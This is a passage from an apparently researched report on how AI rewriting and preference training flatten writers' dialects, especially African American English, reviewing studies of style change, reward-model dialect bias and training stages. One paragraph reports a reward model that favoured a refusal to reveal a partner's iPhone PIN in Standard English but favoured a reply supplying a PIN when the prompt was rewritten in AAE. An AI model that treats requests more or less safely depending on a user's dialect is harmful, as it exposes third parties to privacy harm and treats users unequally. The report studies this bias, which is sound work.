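At least four of the thirteen markers measure how varied the vocabulary is, so it is less striking that all thirteen moved together. The values of *d* are also not fully comparable. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, but for the other markers he divided it by the standard deviation of the texts. Readers may well notice the loss of a third of the contractions more than an 8.5% rise in word length, even though the loss of contractions has a smaller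 *d*. The study involved no readers, so it cannot show which changes people notice.

In one story, for example, a writer describing a breakup says "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 changes this to "I cannot stop crying" and splits a long, breathless sentence into tidy ones. The facts are unchanged, but the writer sounds calmer. Consistent with this, the rewrites used more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (*d* = 0.49) and more abstract nouns (0.58), and fewer words like "because" (−0.47).

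The evidence that models change speech more than other informal writing is mixed. Contractions fell most in the oral histories, with a *d* of −1.15, compared with −0.53 for the Reddit posts and −0.11 for the written recollections. The starting rate alone cannot explain the difference, because the Reddit posts originally had more contractions. This result is worrying because transcribed speech is the closest of these sources to the way people write AAE in texts. In the paper's supplement, however, GPT-5.4 slightly increased contractions in both the Reddit posts and the recollections, and a broader group of voice markers changed most in the Reddit posts.

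The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. Of 58 features of style, Claude reduced the variance of 78%, Gemini 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its original using a few features of style and ignoring the plot. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by guessing.

The models enriched the stories' vocabulary without making the stories more individual. They replaced repeated plain words with varied but predictable ones. GPT-2, used here only to measure predictability, gave the words of the rewrites higher probability on average than those of the originals.

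### What a request to keep one's voice saves

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average *d* by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to what researchers call a large effect. Gemini changed the stories more with this request (0.97) than GPT-5.4 did without it (0.60), so switching models could help a user more than improving the prompt.

Van Nuenen concludes that users can control what a model adds better than what it removes. The request roughly halved the increase in emotion words, for example, but barely slowed the loss of first-person pronouns. Sorting the markers by how much the request helped shows some exceptions:

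| | Request helped a lot | Request helped little |
|---|---|---|
| **Models add** | Abstract nouns (effect 76% smaller), emotion words and longer words (about 55%) | Phrases of hindsight (33%) |
| **Models remove** | Verbs of action and perception (97%), contractions (nearly all) | First-person pronouns and function words (10% to 15%), "because" and similar words (17%) |

The three changes that persisted most are all removals, which supports the conclusion, but the two changes that the request almost eliminated are removals too. The paper presents the idea as "one possible interpretation", and that caution seems right. A user who asks a model to keep her voice can expect to keep her overall rate of contractions, but she should check whether "I" and "because" have disappeared.

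Even contractions are preserved less well than the near-zero average change suggests. GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more of them than the original writers, which implies that Gemini still used fewer. A model with a similar rate to the writer's may also have removed some of the writer's contractions and added others elsewhere.

When Claude was asked to preserve the writer's voice, its average shift fell from 1.29 to 0.93, but its rewrites became more alike. It reduced the variance of 95% of the features, up from 78%, and the typical reduction grew from 26% to 34%. The other two models showed little or no such increase. In one story, the writer worries about a stranger online who has changed their name to "disgusting trash". Claude, told to preserve the writer's voice, added the line "Something inside me shifted." A model can thus respond to "keep my voice" by supplying a stock version of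 a heartfelt voice. Van Nuenen suggests that the request may draw a model's attention to voice, which it then normalises, but calls this explanation speculative.

### Minimal edits and grammar-only edits

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report large changes in meaning even when models are asked for "minimal" edits, and significant ones when they are asked to correct only grammar. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. They had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts, then compared the models' edits with the students' own.

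The result for "minimal" edits is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is different from asking for as few changes as possible. Given that prompt, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", was a fair test, and it produced much smaller shifts. Abdulhai and colleagues represented each essay's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated how far a revision moved it. By one version of this measure, and without the expert's comments, Gemini's shift was 0.039 for grammar edits and 0.347 for "minimal" ones. GPT-5-mini's shifts were 0.051 and 0.240. Chen and Chen likewise counted few changes after grammar-only requests.

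The expert's comments explain some of the remaining change. On another version of the measure, adding them to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the shift for both Gemini and GPT-5-mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so acting on them meant changing more than grammar.

Grammar edits can still do serious damage in individual cases. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion. A writer who checks only whether the edit sounds like her could miss the change in meaning. A small average shift also does not mean that a text in AAE keeps its dialect, since four small edits were enough to standardise the message to the cousin.

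### Is flattening just correction?

Studies of writers from different countries give some reason to think that flattening removes more than mistakes. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to predict an author's native language from the abstract of a research paper. The eight options included American and British English. On abstracts published up to 2015, both classifiers had an F1 score of about 0.72. After Qwen3, Gemma 3 or GPT-4o rewrote those abstracts, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. Across all the periods and models tested, rewriting reduced F1 by 0.146 to 0.354.

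British English is the most useful case here because a British author's spelling and phrasing are not errors. One classifier recognised 56% of the older British abstracts in their original form but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them. It also recognised slightly more American abstracts than before and wrongly labelled many others American. Utami and Sasano see this as a drift toward American English, but their figures suggest that was only part of what happened. The classifier also labelled about 86 of the 400 rewritten abstracts Korean, up from about 47, although only 50 were. Traces of the authors' backgrounds became harder to detect, but the abstracts did not all start to look American.

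There are other reasons for caution. The researchers inferred native languages from authors' names and workplaces. They also averaged the results of three prompts, which ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency, so the effect of proofreading alone is unknown. The classifiers were trained only on unrewritten abstracts, so their unfamiliarity with the new style may account for some of the fall, even where traces of the native language survived.

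Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, avoided that last problem by training separate classifiers on writing with and without AI. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. A classifier could tell Indian from American writers 90.6% of the time when they wrote alone and 83.5% when they had suggestions. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

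AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward that of Americans writing alone (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American participants' writing toward that of Indians writing alone (*d* = 0.12). This may be partly because Indian participants relied more on the suggestions. About 53% of their text came from the AI, compared with 42% for the Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether corrected grammar could explain the convergence. They ran a grammar checker over all the texts and found that suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indians and Americans, though the reduction was statistically significant only for the Americans. If correction had been the main cause, the Indian texts should have improved more. Suggestions also changed the content. Indian participants writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps,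 while those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

In the experiment, people saw suggested phrases while they were still deciding what to say. An assistant that rewrites a finished message already has the writer's details, so it is less likely to replace a mention of Laxmi with one of sweets. The emails are better evidence about style, but they were also written with suggestions rather than edited from finished drafts.

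### Whether writers notice

A writer could in principle undo flattening by editing the rewritten text. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* Their 81 participants chose tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote some alone, and for others they listed a few details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and edited it to sound like themselves.

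Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing, by about half a standard deviation as scored by a program that compares writing styles. But the edited drafts were still much closer in style to AI text than to what the same people wrote alone, and they varied less from person to person. Even so, the participants on average rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written themselves as equally true to their personal style.

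The writers may have overlooked traces of the AI's style, or the program may have measured features they don't care about. People also did different tasks with and without AI, which makes the comparison difficult, since wedding vows may differ from an apology even when the same person writes both without help. The study is therefore better evidence that writers' judgments of style differ from programs' measurements than that the writers are wrong.

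In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment with 100 people, those who had an AI generate much of their essay reported less of their own voice in it than people who wrote without AI did. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so satisfaction is a poor sign that a text has kept its writer's voice.

Some edits that brought drafts closer to a participant's own style introduced British spellings, religious phrases or unusual punctuation. Others introduced what looked like typos. This makes correction harder to distinguish from flattening, since even a mistake can be part of how someone writes. The woman texting her cousin probably still wants "befor" fixed, but she may not want the missing commas added.

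Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues started with AI drafts, so they had no earlier version of their own to compare them with. Someone who asks for a rewrite can compare it with her original and put back anything she misses.

### Missing tests on AAE and queer speech

None of these researchers chose texts because they contained AAE or queer in-group speech. Van Nuenen names dialect as a subject for future work. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* notes that recent research has mostly examined how models generate AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that the preference for SAE matters most when a model continues or edits a user's text, but it tested only continuation. No published study seems to have given an assistant real messages in AAE or queer slang, asked for an ordinary edit and counted what remained. No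 test like van Nuenen's seems to cover models released since March 2026 either.

Repeating van Nuenen's test on such messages would not be enough, because the 13 markers can stay the same when dialect is lost, or even change in the wrong direction. The original text to the cousin and the standardised version both have 21 words, but the original has two contractions ("don't" and "ain't") and the standardised version has three ("isn't", "she's" and "there's"). By that marker, the edit made the text more informal, although it removed nearly all the AAE. In the birthday greeting, changing "dyke" to "woman" would barely affect most of the markers.

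Researchers could test what rewriting removes by collecting messages from AAE speakers and queer writers, adding one obvious typo to each, and asking an assistant to proofread them, improve them, or improve them in the writer's voice. They could then check whether the assistant fixed the typo, which dialect features and reclaimed words it kept, and whether the writers would send the result. Repeating the test with equally casual SAE messages would show how much of the change was due to dialect and how much to informality.

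Test messages would need to come from real speakers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites a 2025 study in which AAE features inserted by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning tests much less than AAE written by people did. An assistant that handles artificial dialect well could still do badly with a real speaker's text to a cousin.

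## Preference training as a cause of flattening

Preference training, the stage in which a model learns from ratings, is one suspected cause of register flattening. Even if raters don't dislike dialect and only slightly prefer the standardised version of a message, training can make the model standardise messages routinely.

### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training starts with raters choosing between two responses to the same request. Suppose a rater sees the text to the cousin, the request "make this better" and two edits. One edit only fixes "befor", while the other also turns the AAE into SAE. The rater picks the one they think is better. Developers collect many thousands of such choices, covering all kinds of requests.

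Raters often disagree, so developers need a way to turn their choices into scores. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score, called its reward (*r*). It assumes that the chance of a rater picking one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For a standardising edit *s* and a dialect-keeping edit *d*:

P(rater picks *s*) = 1 ÷ [ 1 + exp( −( *r*(*s*) − *r*(*d*) ) ) ]

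If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If the standardising edit scores 0.5 higher, it is 62%.

Developers then train a reward model, usually itself a language model, to produce these scores. They adjust it until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can score outputs that no rater has seen.

Finally, developers train the assistant to produce outputs with high rewards, but penalise it for drifting away from the reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this stage. A number called beta (*β*) sets the strength of the penalty. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one output to another no longer gains anything. The trained model, or policy (π), then has this form:

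π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ *β* )

Here *x* is the request, *y* is an output and π_ref is the reference model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model keeps the cousin's dialect in 40% of its edits and standardises it in the other 60%. The standardising edit scores 0.5 higher, and *β* is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of standardising by exp(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 7.4:

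share keeping the dialect = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 7.4) ≈ 0.08

The dialect-keeping edit falls from 40% to about 8%, although raters would pick it 38% of the time. The size of the fall depends on *β*:

| *β* | Odds of standardising multiplied by | Edits that keep the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.4% |

Even with a *β* of 1, the share ends up below the raters' 38%, because the reference model already leaned toward SAE. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that this problem persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the paper's illustration, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the trained model might choose apples 90% of the time. By the formula above, a model that started with no preference would reach 90% with a *β* of about 0.39. In the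 extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the minority's choice disappears.

The same training would favour dialect if raters did. If they picked the dialect-keeping edit 62% of the time, its share would rise from 40% to 83%. But the method averages raters together. A 62% preference for the standardising edit could mean that everyone leans slightly toward SAE, or that one rater in ten speaks AAE and always picks the dialect-keeping edit, while the others pick the standardising one 69% of the time. The reward model learns the same score in both cases.

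A larger difference in reward can make a model's tendency look like a fixed rule. Suppose that before preference training, a model keeps "dyke" in 90% of its edits of the birthday greeting, but raters prefer "amazing woman" 88% of the time because they dislike seeing a slur. That preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2. With a *β* of 0.25, the trained model would keep "dyke" in only 0.3% of its edits.

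These figures describe where training would end if it reached the best trade-off for this exact request. In practice, developers stop earlier, and most users' messages never appear in training, so the effect on those messages depends on how the learned preference generalises. Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, towards the same trade-off.

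### Seventeen reward models and two kinds of AAE

Reward models can learn stylistic preferences from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding list-favouring examples that amounted to 0.7% of the data raised the rate at which a reward model preferred lists from 51% to 77.5% of comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and traced such biases to skewed training data.

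*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models had also learned to favor some dialects over others. Twelve were separate reward models and five were models trained with DPO, which can score an output by how much that training raised its probability. The researchers removed programming questions from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, which left 1,843 prompts. They then converted the prompts and replies to AAE with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

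The first test measured how often each reward model scored the better reply higher. All 17 models did worse in AAE than in SAE. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt in SAE asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model gave the higher score to a reply that refused. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a reply that supplied "1234". A reward model with this weakness could lead an assistant to respond less safely to AAE speakers. But the test doesn't show that the models score replies lower for being in AAE, because both replies were in the same dialect.

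The second test compared the AAE and SAE versions of the same reply. All 17 models scored the SAE version higher, with effect sizes (*d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. A third test measured whether the models preferred AAE replies when the prompt was also in AAE. They all scored SAE replies higher, by a *d* of 0.34 to 0.85 for AAE prompts and 0.39 to 0.96 for SAE prompts, so the user's dialect made little difference.

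Mire and colleagues got a different result when they used AAE that people had written. They combined two collections, including the one by Deas and colleagues, to get 2,365 AAE texts with SAE versions by human translators. On these texts, more models favoured AAE than SAE.

| | Converted by rules | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Replies from AI systems | Mostly tweets, some other online text and speech |
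| Models scoring SAE higher | 17 | 6 |
| Models scoring AAE higher | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of *d* (positive favours SAE) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| AAE share estimated by a dialect classifier | 10% | 39% |

The type of model accounts for some of the lean toward AAE. Four of the five DPO models favoured AAE, including the three with the largest effects. Of the 12 separate reward models, five favoured AAE, five favoured the other variety and two showed no clear preference.

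Mire and colleagues also correlated each model's scores with how strongly a classifier associated each text with AAE. On the human-written collection, nine models scored more AAE-like texts lower and eight scored them higher. They think this partly connects the two results. The support is weak because texts in the collection that differ in dialect can also differ in topic and profanity, whereas the paired comparison holds the content fixed.

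### Does rule-made AAE inflate the result?

AAE itself probably did not cause the low scores. The dialect classifier found the converted replies only slightly more AAE-like than the originals (10% against 6%), yet the models penalised them heavily. If AAE were the cause, the human-written AAE should have been penalised more, because it was far more distinctive, but on average the models did not penalise it.

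The conversion also introduced oddities. AAE speakers had rated text from the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one converted reply, the assistant offers to look at blood test results if the user will "uploat" them. A reward model may score that lower as a typo. Mire and colleagues did not test SAE replies with a similar number of odd spellings, so their results don't show how much of the penalty was for dialect.

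The human-written texts also have problems. They came without prompts, so the researchers scored each one as a reply with no prompt, and most were tweets, which are very different from the replies that reward models learn from. A model might penalize AAE in an explanation of blood tests but not in a tweet, because it has learned that explanations are formal. An editing request falls between the two tests because it contains both a casual message by a real person and a prompt to improve it.

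Tests that use artificial dialect can also understate a bias, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* points out. But the evidence for that comes mostly from tests of how well a model understands or reasons about a text. The reward models scored how good a text was, and strange spelling could affect those scores differently.

A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found weaker and less consistent effects. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in SAE and in AAE, with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem. The models tended to score the answer higher after SAE for algorithm problems but after AAE for logic and planning problems, and all the differences were small (*d* of at most 0.25). In one group of related reward models, a preference for SAE became a smaller preference for AAE when the developers started from an instruction-tuned model instead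 of a base model, which has only been pretrained. Only the questions varied in dialect, so the results don't show how these models would score two edits of the same message.

Yang also had the models score single words as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This doesn't establish a preference for dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English.

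The finding about AAE replies to AAE prompts is also the hardest to call a bias. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists and other native speakers of several national varieties of English which grammatical features an AI system should use in its own replies. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the features on a standard list. AAE was not among the varieties, but Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. A reward model that favours SAE replies may partly reflect what users want from a chatbot, but training with it would still teach a model the wrong preference for editing, where the words are the user's own.

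### Models before and after preference training

A bias in a reward model matters only if it affects the assistant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early check of this. It compared nine models at different stages of training, all built on Llama 2 or Mistral and with about seven billion parameters. The models read conversations from a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and tried to guess the secret word.

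Before instruction tuning, the models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of around one percentage point between varieties. Training widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points. Most of the change came from instruction tuning, which raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Ryan and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as "far less impactful", though it significantly improved one model's accuracy for American English alone.

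Ryan and colleagues also found a case where a reward model's bias did not carry over to the chatbot trained with it. The reward model used to train the chatbot Starling scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States, but Starling's own ranking of countries closely matched that of other models built on Mistral. They concluded that reward models have little influence on topics missing from the training prompts. If that also holds for dialect, a reward model's bias against AAE might not affect an assistant whose preference training included almost no AAE.

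The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023, it tested comprehension rather than writing, and it did not include AAE. However, a newer test much closer to this report's subject supports its finding about instruction tuning.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of post-training. They wrote 287 requests in SAE and converted them to informal SAE, British spelling, AAE and several other varieties. They then measured how much a model's replies changed with the user's wording. A score of 1 means that the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means that they did not differ. These are the scores for OLMo-2-13B, from the Allen Institute for AI:

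| User's wording | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal SAE | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| British spelling | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| AAE | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Preference training made models match informal style less in all ten families and British spelling less in nine, which is good evidence that it makes replies more uniform. Its share of the overall decline varies by model. In OLMo-2-13B, instruction tuning caused about two-thirds of the decline in matching British spelling, but in the smaller OLMo-2-7B, preference training caused slightly more than half.

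Preference training could remove very little AAE because the models used almost none by that stage. OLMo-2-7B's base model scored only 0.022 when continuing the user's text, and the score was near zero after instruction tuning. The models could still write AAE when asked. After preference training, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of the rate in real AAE when asked to reply in it, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies.

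Kou and colleagues then looked for preferences that uniform replies might hide. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in AAE and one in SAE, and measured how preference training changed the probability of each. If training taught a model to match its users, the AAE reply should have gained more when the user wrote in AAE than when the user wrote in SAE. In nine of the ten families, it gained less. The effect was tiny per token (0.018 on a logarithmic scale for OLMo-2-7B), but over a 100-token reply it would reduce the relative odds of the AAE version by a factor of about six.

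In all ten families, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, a colloquial variety of English in Singapore, once the researchers adjusted for how probable each reply already was. Prestige could explain this, but so could the fact that spelling is easier to match than grammar. A different test, which the researchers had registered in advance, gave a clear result in only two families. Instruction tuning showed the same contrast, so preference training is not its only source.

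### What retraining showed

Comparing released models cannot prove what caused a change, so Kou and colleagues reran preference training on a small model, OLMo-2-1B. They added pairs in which the preferred reply was in AAE or Singlish and the rejected one was in SAE. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs, up to 14% of the data, had no detectable effect. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model began to match users' dialect features that were absent from the added pairs, but it also began inserting dialect into replies to SAE users.

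Preference data can therefore change how a model handles dialect, but it took a far larger share of the data than the 0.7% that made a reward model favor lists. This experiment measured the trained model's writing, which is harder to shift than the reward model scores measured in the list experiment.

A more carefully designed set of pairs worked better. Some pairs taught the model to prefer a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message, some to reject exaggeration, and some to answer SAE users in SAE. Matching rose by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect for SAE users. The gain was only 0.017 on a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

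A further comparison used the dialect-matching replies as instruction-tuning examples instead of preferred answers, and matching did not improve. This suggests that preferences matter more than examples, but it was a single run, and the ordinary preference training that followed may have undone whatever the model learned from the examples.

### The argument step by step

Blaming preference training for the loss of dialect in edits requires four claims to be true.

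The first claim is that raters prefer standardised edits. None of these studies asked raters to choose between two edits of an AAE message. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research attributing models' repetitive outputs to typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text, and SAE would sound more familiar to most raters. The raters are often models, and three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied had learned from GPT-4's judgments. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models gave AAE tweets lower scores for positive traits even when judging them separately. As its title states, the bias grew when the models compared the two dialects directly. Preference training relies on direct comparisons, so this is a reason to take the claim seriously.

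For preference training to cause flattening, reward models must also learn the preference. Mire and colleagues showed this for chatbot replies in rule-generated African American English (AAE), but not for AAE written by people.

The preference must then affect how the assistant handles messages in dialect. Starling shows that it may not. In the preference data for OLMo-2-7B, a detector found possible dialect features in only 0.81% of prompts, and such detectors often flag users' requests by mistake. A general preference for polished prose could still carry over from SAE prompts to AAE ones, which would explain why informal style suffered in every family.

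The last claim is that the assistant kept more dialect before preference training than after it. For replies, this is nearly false, since instruction-tuned models already used almost no AAE in them. If a model keeps the dialect in only 1% of its edits, the formula gives a drop to 0.14% for a reward difference of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.25. That is a larger proportional fall than in the first example, but a user would hardly notice it because the starting share is so low. Edits may start from a much higher share than replies, because the model can copy the user's words.

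Several other causes could produce the same result:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little AAE in pretraining | Base models predict AAE less well and rarely match it in replies | Trained models can still write it when asked |
| Filters that remove AAE from training data | One widely used web collection lost far more AAE than white-aligned English | No study has traced the loss to a model's edits |
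| Instruction-tuning examples in polished SAE | Most of the dialect gap in Ryan and colleagues' test appeared at this stage | Matching of informal style kept falling afterwards |
| The word "improve" in the request | Requests for grammar corrections alone cause much smaller changes | "Rewrite" changes style about as much as "improve" |

The most direct evidence is for pretraining. Yang measured how well nine base models predicted the same reasoning problems in AAE and SAE, and all nine did worse on AAE. On average, they gave each AAE token a little over half the probability of an SAE token. The tokenizer does not seem to explain Yang's wider results, because the accuracy gap between dialects did not consistently narrow when instruction-tuned models read the problems character by character.

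*DiaLLM* (2026) argues that later training can shape what a model writes but cannot add dialect that pretraining left out, which is a good reason to include more dialect in pretraining. But missing pretraining data can't fully explain why some models write AAE when asked and otherwise avoid it. Their avoidance must also depend on what training taught them, or failed to teach them, about when to use it.

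Instruction tuning is therefore at least as likely as preference training to have caused the loss of AAE. The evidence against preference training is stronger for the general loss of informality and variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Liu, which found that instruction tuning preserved the diversity of models' outputs and DPO reduced it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the stylistic range of human writing. This is consistent with Liu's finding, but the models that did worse had generally been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of the two stages. All of this evidence comes from replies, stories and continued text, so how much each stage changes an edit remains unknown.

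### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers can rarely separate the effects of the training stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) attributes this to most developers releasing no intermediate models and many now alternating between training methods instead of using them in sequence. The OLMo-2 models are an exception and would suit a test of editing.

Researchers could reuse the messages from the proposed test of what rewriting removes, including the casual SAE ones for comparison. They would pair each message with two edits, one that fixes only the typo and one that also standardises the dialect or, for the SAE messages, makes the style formal. They could then compare the probabilities that the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained models give to the two edits when asked to fix the typos, rewrite the message or improve it. A few worked examples in the prompt would help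 the base model perform the task.

If pretraining causes the flattening, the base model should already favour the standardising edit. If the wording of the request causes it, the preference should appear when the model is asked to "improve" the text and largely disappear when it is asked to "fix the typos". A jump in the preference between two training stages would suggest that the training in between caused it, but would not show which part of the training data was responsible.

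Retraining could show whether instruction tuning or preference training is the main cause of flattening. Researchers could start with one base model and tune it on examples that either formalise casual drafts or correct only their errors. They could then train each version on preferences from ordinary raters, on preferences from AAE speakers, or on no preferences at all, giving six models. If instruction tuning is the main cause, the choice of examples should matter most, whoever does the rating. If preference training is the main cause, the models should behave similarly before preference training and then diverge according to who rated them. Testing the effect of filtered data would cost more because it would require pretraining two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

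The raters' choices would be useful even before any training. If ordinary raters picked the edit that keeps the dialect as often as the one that standardises it, the argument that preference training causes flattening would fail, because it assumes that raters prefer standardised edits.

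## Preserving a writer's dialect and imitating it

An assistant can keep a writer's dialect without writing any dialect of its own. Suppose a woman drafts a message to her sister and asks an assistant to fix the spelling:

> Daddy be fixing that car evry weekend and it still don't run.

The assistant could respond in several ways that all involve African American English (AAE):

| What the assistant does | What it writes |
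|---|---|
| Preserves her dialect | "Daddy be fixing that car every weekend and it still don't run." |
| Adds features she did not use | "Daddy be fixin' on that ol' car every weekend and it still don't never run, chile." |
| Answers her in dialect | "I gotchu, sis! Yo daddy stay under that hood," followed by the corrected message |

Suppose a woman writes a message to her sister in African American English (AAE) and asks an assistant to correct the spelling. The assistant can do that while preserving her dialect. If it adds dialect features, her sister will receive them under her name and may wonder who she is imitating. If the assistant uses AAE in its own reply to the woman, her sister won't see it, but the woman may not want a computer program to call her "sis". Another user might enjoy it. The assistant can't tell from the draft which she would prefer, because using AAE with her sister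 is not a request for others to use it with her.

Preserving dialect also takes the least skill. The assistant only has to copy "be fixing" and "don't", whereas to write new AAE it has to know when a speaker would use each form. Some requests, such as the woman asking for a longer message, require the assistant to write new sentences in her name. If it writes them in Standard American English (SAE), they will clash with hers, and if it writes them in AAE, it will be imitating her dialect. The same problem arises with every phrase autocomplete suggests.

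Research on dialect in AI mostly measures what a model adds or how it answers. Kou and colleagues, for example, ignored any run of four or more words copied from the request when they scored replies. An assistant that returned the message about the car with only "evry" corrected would score zero, although it had kept all the dialect. On their scale, where 1 is a full match, the five commercial chatbots they tested scored at most 0.009 for AAE but 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. So these chatbots sometimes answer Pidgin in Pidgin but almost never answer AAE in AAE. The scores don't measure how well the chatbots would proofread.

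Oh and colleagues worked with linguists and native speakers, who all rated the filler "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", as common in their variety but said a model should not write it. Their objection to a model writing "like" is not a reason for an editor to delete it from a user's text.

### Hurt by corrections, uneasy about imitation

Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans who had used AI writing tools and had strong feelings about these tools both correcting and imitating their dialect. They recruited participants through the lead author's social media, group chats and university channels. Of 172 people who answered a screening survey, 71 qualified and 13 completed the study. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants shared their screens and talked through the spelling and grammar suggestions that Google Docs had made. ChatGPT then continued the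 gossip they had written.

The corrections hurt some of them. One woman said she hated the red line under her name and felt self-conscious about words the software marked. A man said the software always flagged his middle name. Another woman said the corrections make Black people feel that they don't know how to talk properly. A student objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". The woman who complained that autocorrect changed "fleek" to "flake" concluded that such tools were not "built for us".

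Several of these complaints are about names, not grammar. A company could fix those by adding names to a dictionary, but a grammar checker would still mark "she at church" as an error. A red line leaves the text unchanged, whereas an assistant that rewrites a whole message can remove the dialect without marking the change, so the writer has to find it herself.

Participants also valued the tools. One man thought they helped Black people communicate confidently with others around the world. The woman who said the tools were not built for her community also uses Grammarly, a writing checker, to sound more intelligent. She found this useful but uncomfortable, because the result sounds like "an American person, or like a Caucasian person", though she does not consider those the same thing.

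One graduate student objected to imitation. She called it "almost disrespectful" for ChatGPT to continue what she was saying, and thought it should stick to answering questions. She disliked having her community's language repeated back to her by something she could not identify with. But she also wanted AI to understand AAE, and thought it might sometimes communicate in AAE if it avoided stereotypes. Two men said the tools should be able to converse in AAE.

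The participants therefore disagreed about whether AI should use AAE, and the graduate student's view depended on what the AI was using it for. They complained more consistently that autocorrect failed to preserve their dialect. A study of thirteen mostly well-educated volunteers cannot show how common these reactions are. Celebrity gossip in one participant's text suggests that the sessions took place in 2023, so ChatGPT's imitation may have improved since. The interviewer asked ChatGPT to continue the stories in the participants' vernacular, and people may judge an imitation more kindly when they have asked for it themselves.

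### When people want a model to write AAE

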